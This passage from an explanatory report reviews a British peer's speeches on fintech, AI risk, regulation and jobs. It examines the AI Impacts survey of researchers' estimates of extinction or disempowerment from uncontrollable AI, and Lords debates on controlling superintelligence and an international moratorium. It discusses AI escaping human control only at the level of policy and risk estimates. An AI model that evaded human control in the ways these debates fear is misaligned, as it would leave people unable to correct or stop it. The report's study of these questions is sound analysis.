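He also made his main statement on blockchain in the 2018 speech, calling it a "game-changer for the future". He expected shared ledgers to become a significant part of future databases and to make government and business more transparent. He gave no examples, and he did not mention blockchain in any of his five later speeches, although he took several posts in digital assets in those years.

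He said more about fintech. In a debate on growth and jobs on 11 July 2019 (Parallel Parliament, *Economic Environment*, 2019), he argued that it was the key to financial inclusion, which means giving everyone access to basic financial services. He said that 1.3 million working adults in Britain had no bank account and that 16 million people had less than £100 in savings. He credited tax reliefs for investors with keeping many fintech start-ups going, and asked for more visas for skilled workers. But he said that 10 per cent of households had no internet access and that 30 per cent of people over 65 had never used a computer. Fintech companies would struggle to reach these people through an app.

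He also regularly raised the funding of small technology firms. In 2022 he asked about the AI committee's proposed growth fund, and on 31 October 2024 he called the British and European technology sector "massively underpowered and underfunded" compared with America's. In that speech, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Science and Technology* (2024), he said that Britain was good at research but bad at turning it into large companies, and that many university spin-outs had given up substantial stakes to foreign investors. He asked for a taskforce across government departments to simplify funding for growing firms.

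He also wanted the government to use AI itself. In July 2023 he suggested that the Department for Work and Pensions could use its data to build algorithms that would make the department more efficient and support the public better. Earlier in the same debate, Lord Browne of Ladyton had described growing concern about the secretive use of AI against alleged benefit fraud, and called the Dutch experience a lesson to everyone.

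In his last speech, on 17 March 2026, St John asked what ministers were doing to find savings with AI in public procurement, the goods and services that government buys. According to Hansard, he estimated that procurement cost over £300 billion a year and said that even "modest inefficiencies" could waste tens of billions. Waste of £20 billion would be almost 7 per cent of that spending, which is more than modest, but a saving of 1 per cent would still be worth £3 billion.

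### Declarations of interest

St John declared no business interest in the printed text of these speeches and questions. In the July 2023 debate, by contrast, Lord Holmes of Richmond declared his registered technology interests, and Lord Houghton of Richmond declared his advisory roles with technology companies. St John was a registered director of two Qredo bodies at the time, but Qredo's business was digital-asset custody, which he did not discuss.

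His speech in May 2022, which briefly praised fintech for using AI to tackle financial exclusion, was probably the closest to his business interests. By November 2021 he had registered several fintech posts, including one with a mobile-payments company for Africans without bank accounts. He made no declaration, but that is not evidence that he broke the rules, because members have to declare only relevant interests and it is debatable whether such a post was relevant to a debate on British AI policy.

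### The extinction survey

St John's fullest statement on the dangers of AI came on 24 July 2023. He told the House that he had listened the day before to a podcast called "The AI Dilemma". He was alarmed by its claim that half of leading AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction because people could not control AI, but said he did not share "that alarmist approach".

His wording closely matches a sentence on the website of Tristan Harris, an American campaigner on technology ethics. According to Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, the claim was the main argument of a popular talk by Harris.

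The number comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two major machine-learning conferences in 2021. Of these, 738 responded, a rate of 17 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that each person saw only some of the questions and that 162 answered the one behind the claim.

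The question was how likely humans' inability to control future advanced AI was to cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, so at least half of respondents gave that figure or a higher one. The claim St John heard was close to this result, but it left out disempowerment. Someone who expected humans to survive but permanently lose control of their future could have given the same answer.

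A different random group answered a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and their median was only 5 per cent. This is odd, because losing control is just one way AI could cause such a disaster. AI Impacts suggests the difference may be due to chance, or to people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

The article on Upcarta objects that only 4 per cent responded, a figure that probably comes from dividing the 162 answers by the number of people contacted. That is misleading, because most participants never saw the question. A more serious problem is that 83 per cent of those contacted did not take part, and researchers who worried about AI may have been keener to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises how AI Impacts framed its questions about extinction.

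However, a larger survey in October 2023, three months after St John's speech, produced much the same result. The question about control was answered by 661 researchers, and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance. The share was between 38 and 47 per cent for other wordings. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not necessarily good forecasters. They cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while AI experts put it at 3 per cent.

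These surveys are good evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously, but weak evidence of how large it is. St John could reasonably think 10 per cent was too high, but the view he called alarmist was common in the field.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

St John rejected it because he saw no existential threat "while the focus is on narrow AI". He said that general AI, which could handle most intellectual work, was still theoretical.

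Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, had argued the opposite earlier in the debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He said that two decades of work had produced no credible, agreed method of controlling a machine more intelligent than people. He also quoted a statement, signed by leaders of Google, OpenAI and other AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fairfax was worried about where research was heading, so saying that general AI did not yet exist did little to answer him.

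Other members shared some of St John's doubts. Lord Rees of Ludlow, for example, worried less about a takeover by superintelligent machines than about society coming to depend on computer networks that might fail.

St John's premise soon became outdated. In January 2026 Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, told the House about a Google DeepMind scale that runs from level 1, roughly the ability of an unskilled person, to level 5, better than every human. The scale put general AI at level 1, so by that measure it already existed in a basic form. Tarassenko thought the next generation of leading models would probably go further (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

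St John did not mention extinction in his later speeches, but on 26 January 2026 he asked a minister about the economic and labour-market risks of superintelligent AI "as distinct from generative AI", the kind that produces text and images. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* prints the exchange. It is unclear from his question whether he had changed his mind about the danger to human survival.

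### A moratorium

In 2023 St John also said, without giving reasons, that he did not believe a moratorium on AI development was possible. Members of the Lords argued the point in more detail on 29 January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government about the narrower idea of an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. St John did not speak in that exchange.

Hunt argued that AI companies were openly racing to build superintelligence, and that each felt compelled to go faster because its competitors did. He said no country wanted to lose control of its military systems or infrastructure, so even rivals had a reason to agree. According to Parallel Parliament, he noted that governments had agreed a nuclear arms treaty during the Cold War and later a ban on chemical weapons. He also wanted Britain to set rules early, as it had for embryo research, where Baroness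 Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days.

Two of his supporters were connected with St John's own arguments. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, cited the 2022 survey as a reason for a moratorium. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the AI committee on which St John sat, said he had joined an international call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely.

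The main objection to a moratorium was practical. Tarassenko thought it could not be enforced, and Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, considered it desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was US president. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, said that superintelligent AI would be easier to build in secret than nuclear weapons, so a one-sided ban might let North Korea or a terrorist group develop it first.

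Markham's point is a strong objection to a ban by Britain or the West alone, but Hunt wanted an international one. It also depends on superintelligence taking few resources to build. In 2023 Lord Ravensdale had told the House that the government's planned supercomputers would let the whole British state train only one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had done so. Projects that need so much computing power would be easier to detect, although later improvements could reduce the amount they need.

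St John's doubts about whether a moratorium could work therefore had support, even from people who took the danger seriously. But a difficult agreement may still be worth attempting if the danger is great enough, and he had largely dismissed the danger because he considered general AI theoretical.

### Regulation

In July 2023, St John welcomed what he called the government's "light touch" approach to regulating AI. The policy, set out in a white paper that March, was to give existing regulators common principles instead of creating a general AI law. He wanted these regulators to work together, learn more about the technology and gather more evidence. He noted that financial services already had stricter rules on AI than any other sector.

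This was close to what his committee had recommended in 2018, but some of his colleagues now wanted stronger regulation. Ravensdale, who opened the 2023 debate, asked for the principles to have legal force. By January 2026 Clement-Jones was arguing that regulators could not control how people used a system once it was more intelligent than the regulators, so the government had to regulate its development too. His argument is a serious problem for St John's approach, which works best for AI with a limited purpose, such as a medical device that a health regulator can test.

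On 14 January 2025, after talks between Britain and China, he also asked what agreements on AI governance the two countries were discussing. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, had no answer and promised to write, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue Debate* (2025). In his reply, *FST letter on AI governance* (Livermore, 2024), which is dated 27 January 2024, evidently a slip for 2025, he listed an agreement with the American AI Safety Institute and a Council of Europe convention, among other things, but mentioned no negotiations with China on AI.

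Britain had no general AI law when St John retired. In June 2026 Lord Holmes, another former member of the AI committee, was still calling for one (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### Jobs

In November 2018 St John expected AI to replace call-centre staff, accountants, lorry drivers and people who decide on credit. He said there would be "masses of job losses" but that new jobs would replace those lost. In July 2019 he spoke of a "potential threat of massive job losses" without repeating that reassurance.

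By July 2023 he was more confident. He said people generally accepted that the long-term effect on British employment would be "broadly neutral", but did not name a source. Lord Bilimoria, who had spoken earlier, attributed the same conclusion to the accountancy firm PwC, which also thought that 7 per cent of British jobs were at high risk. Many people may suffer even if the total number of jobs stays the same, because a redundant accountant, for example, may not be able to do the new jobs.

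St John then asked ministers about the subject four times in eight months. The exchanges appear in Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Jobs Market* (2025), Parallel Parliament (2025), the January 2026 debate on superintelligent AI and Parallel Parliament's *Jobs Market Debate* (2026):

| Date | What he asked about | What the minister answered |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | AI's effect on jobs, and retraining | Lord Katz referred to the coming industrial strategy and support for young people |
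| 13 November 2025 | Jobs lost and created, and the plan for skills | Baroness Sherlock cited a forecast that AI would create 170 million jobs worldwide in five years and displace 90 million |
| 26 January 2026 | Economic risks of superintelligent AI | Baroness Lloyd described research on whether people could keep control of AI |
| 5 February 2026 | The number and type of jobs most affected | Lord Katz cited free AI courses, a target of training 10 million workers and a new research unit |

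No minister said how many British jobs were at risk or which ones.

In his last speech, six weeks after the final question, St John said that AI would displace workers, particularly in administrative, professional and middle-income jobs. He could not assume that the labour market would "adjust itself organically". He asked about large-scale retraining, incentives for businesses to retrain staff, and closer cooperation between industry, government and education. He warned that without such measures, opportunities might grow for some people and shrink for many others. He had supported training since 2018, but now he wanted the government to act deliberately because he no longer trusted the market to provide enough suitable jobs.

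Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the British government's first assessment, published in January 2026, found that hiring was falling faster in occupations more exposed to AI but did not establish whether AI was the cause. This fits his concern about uneven effects, but it does not show that AI was already displacing people in the jobs he named.

In July 2026, after he had left the House, the government described two measures that partly answered his call for retraining. These were a £187 million programme for digital skills and a £20 million scheme in which employers, unions and young people would redesign roles in digital and technology work (Westminster Brief, *Employment*, 2026).
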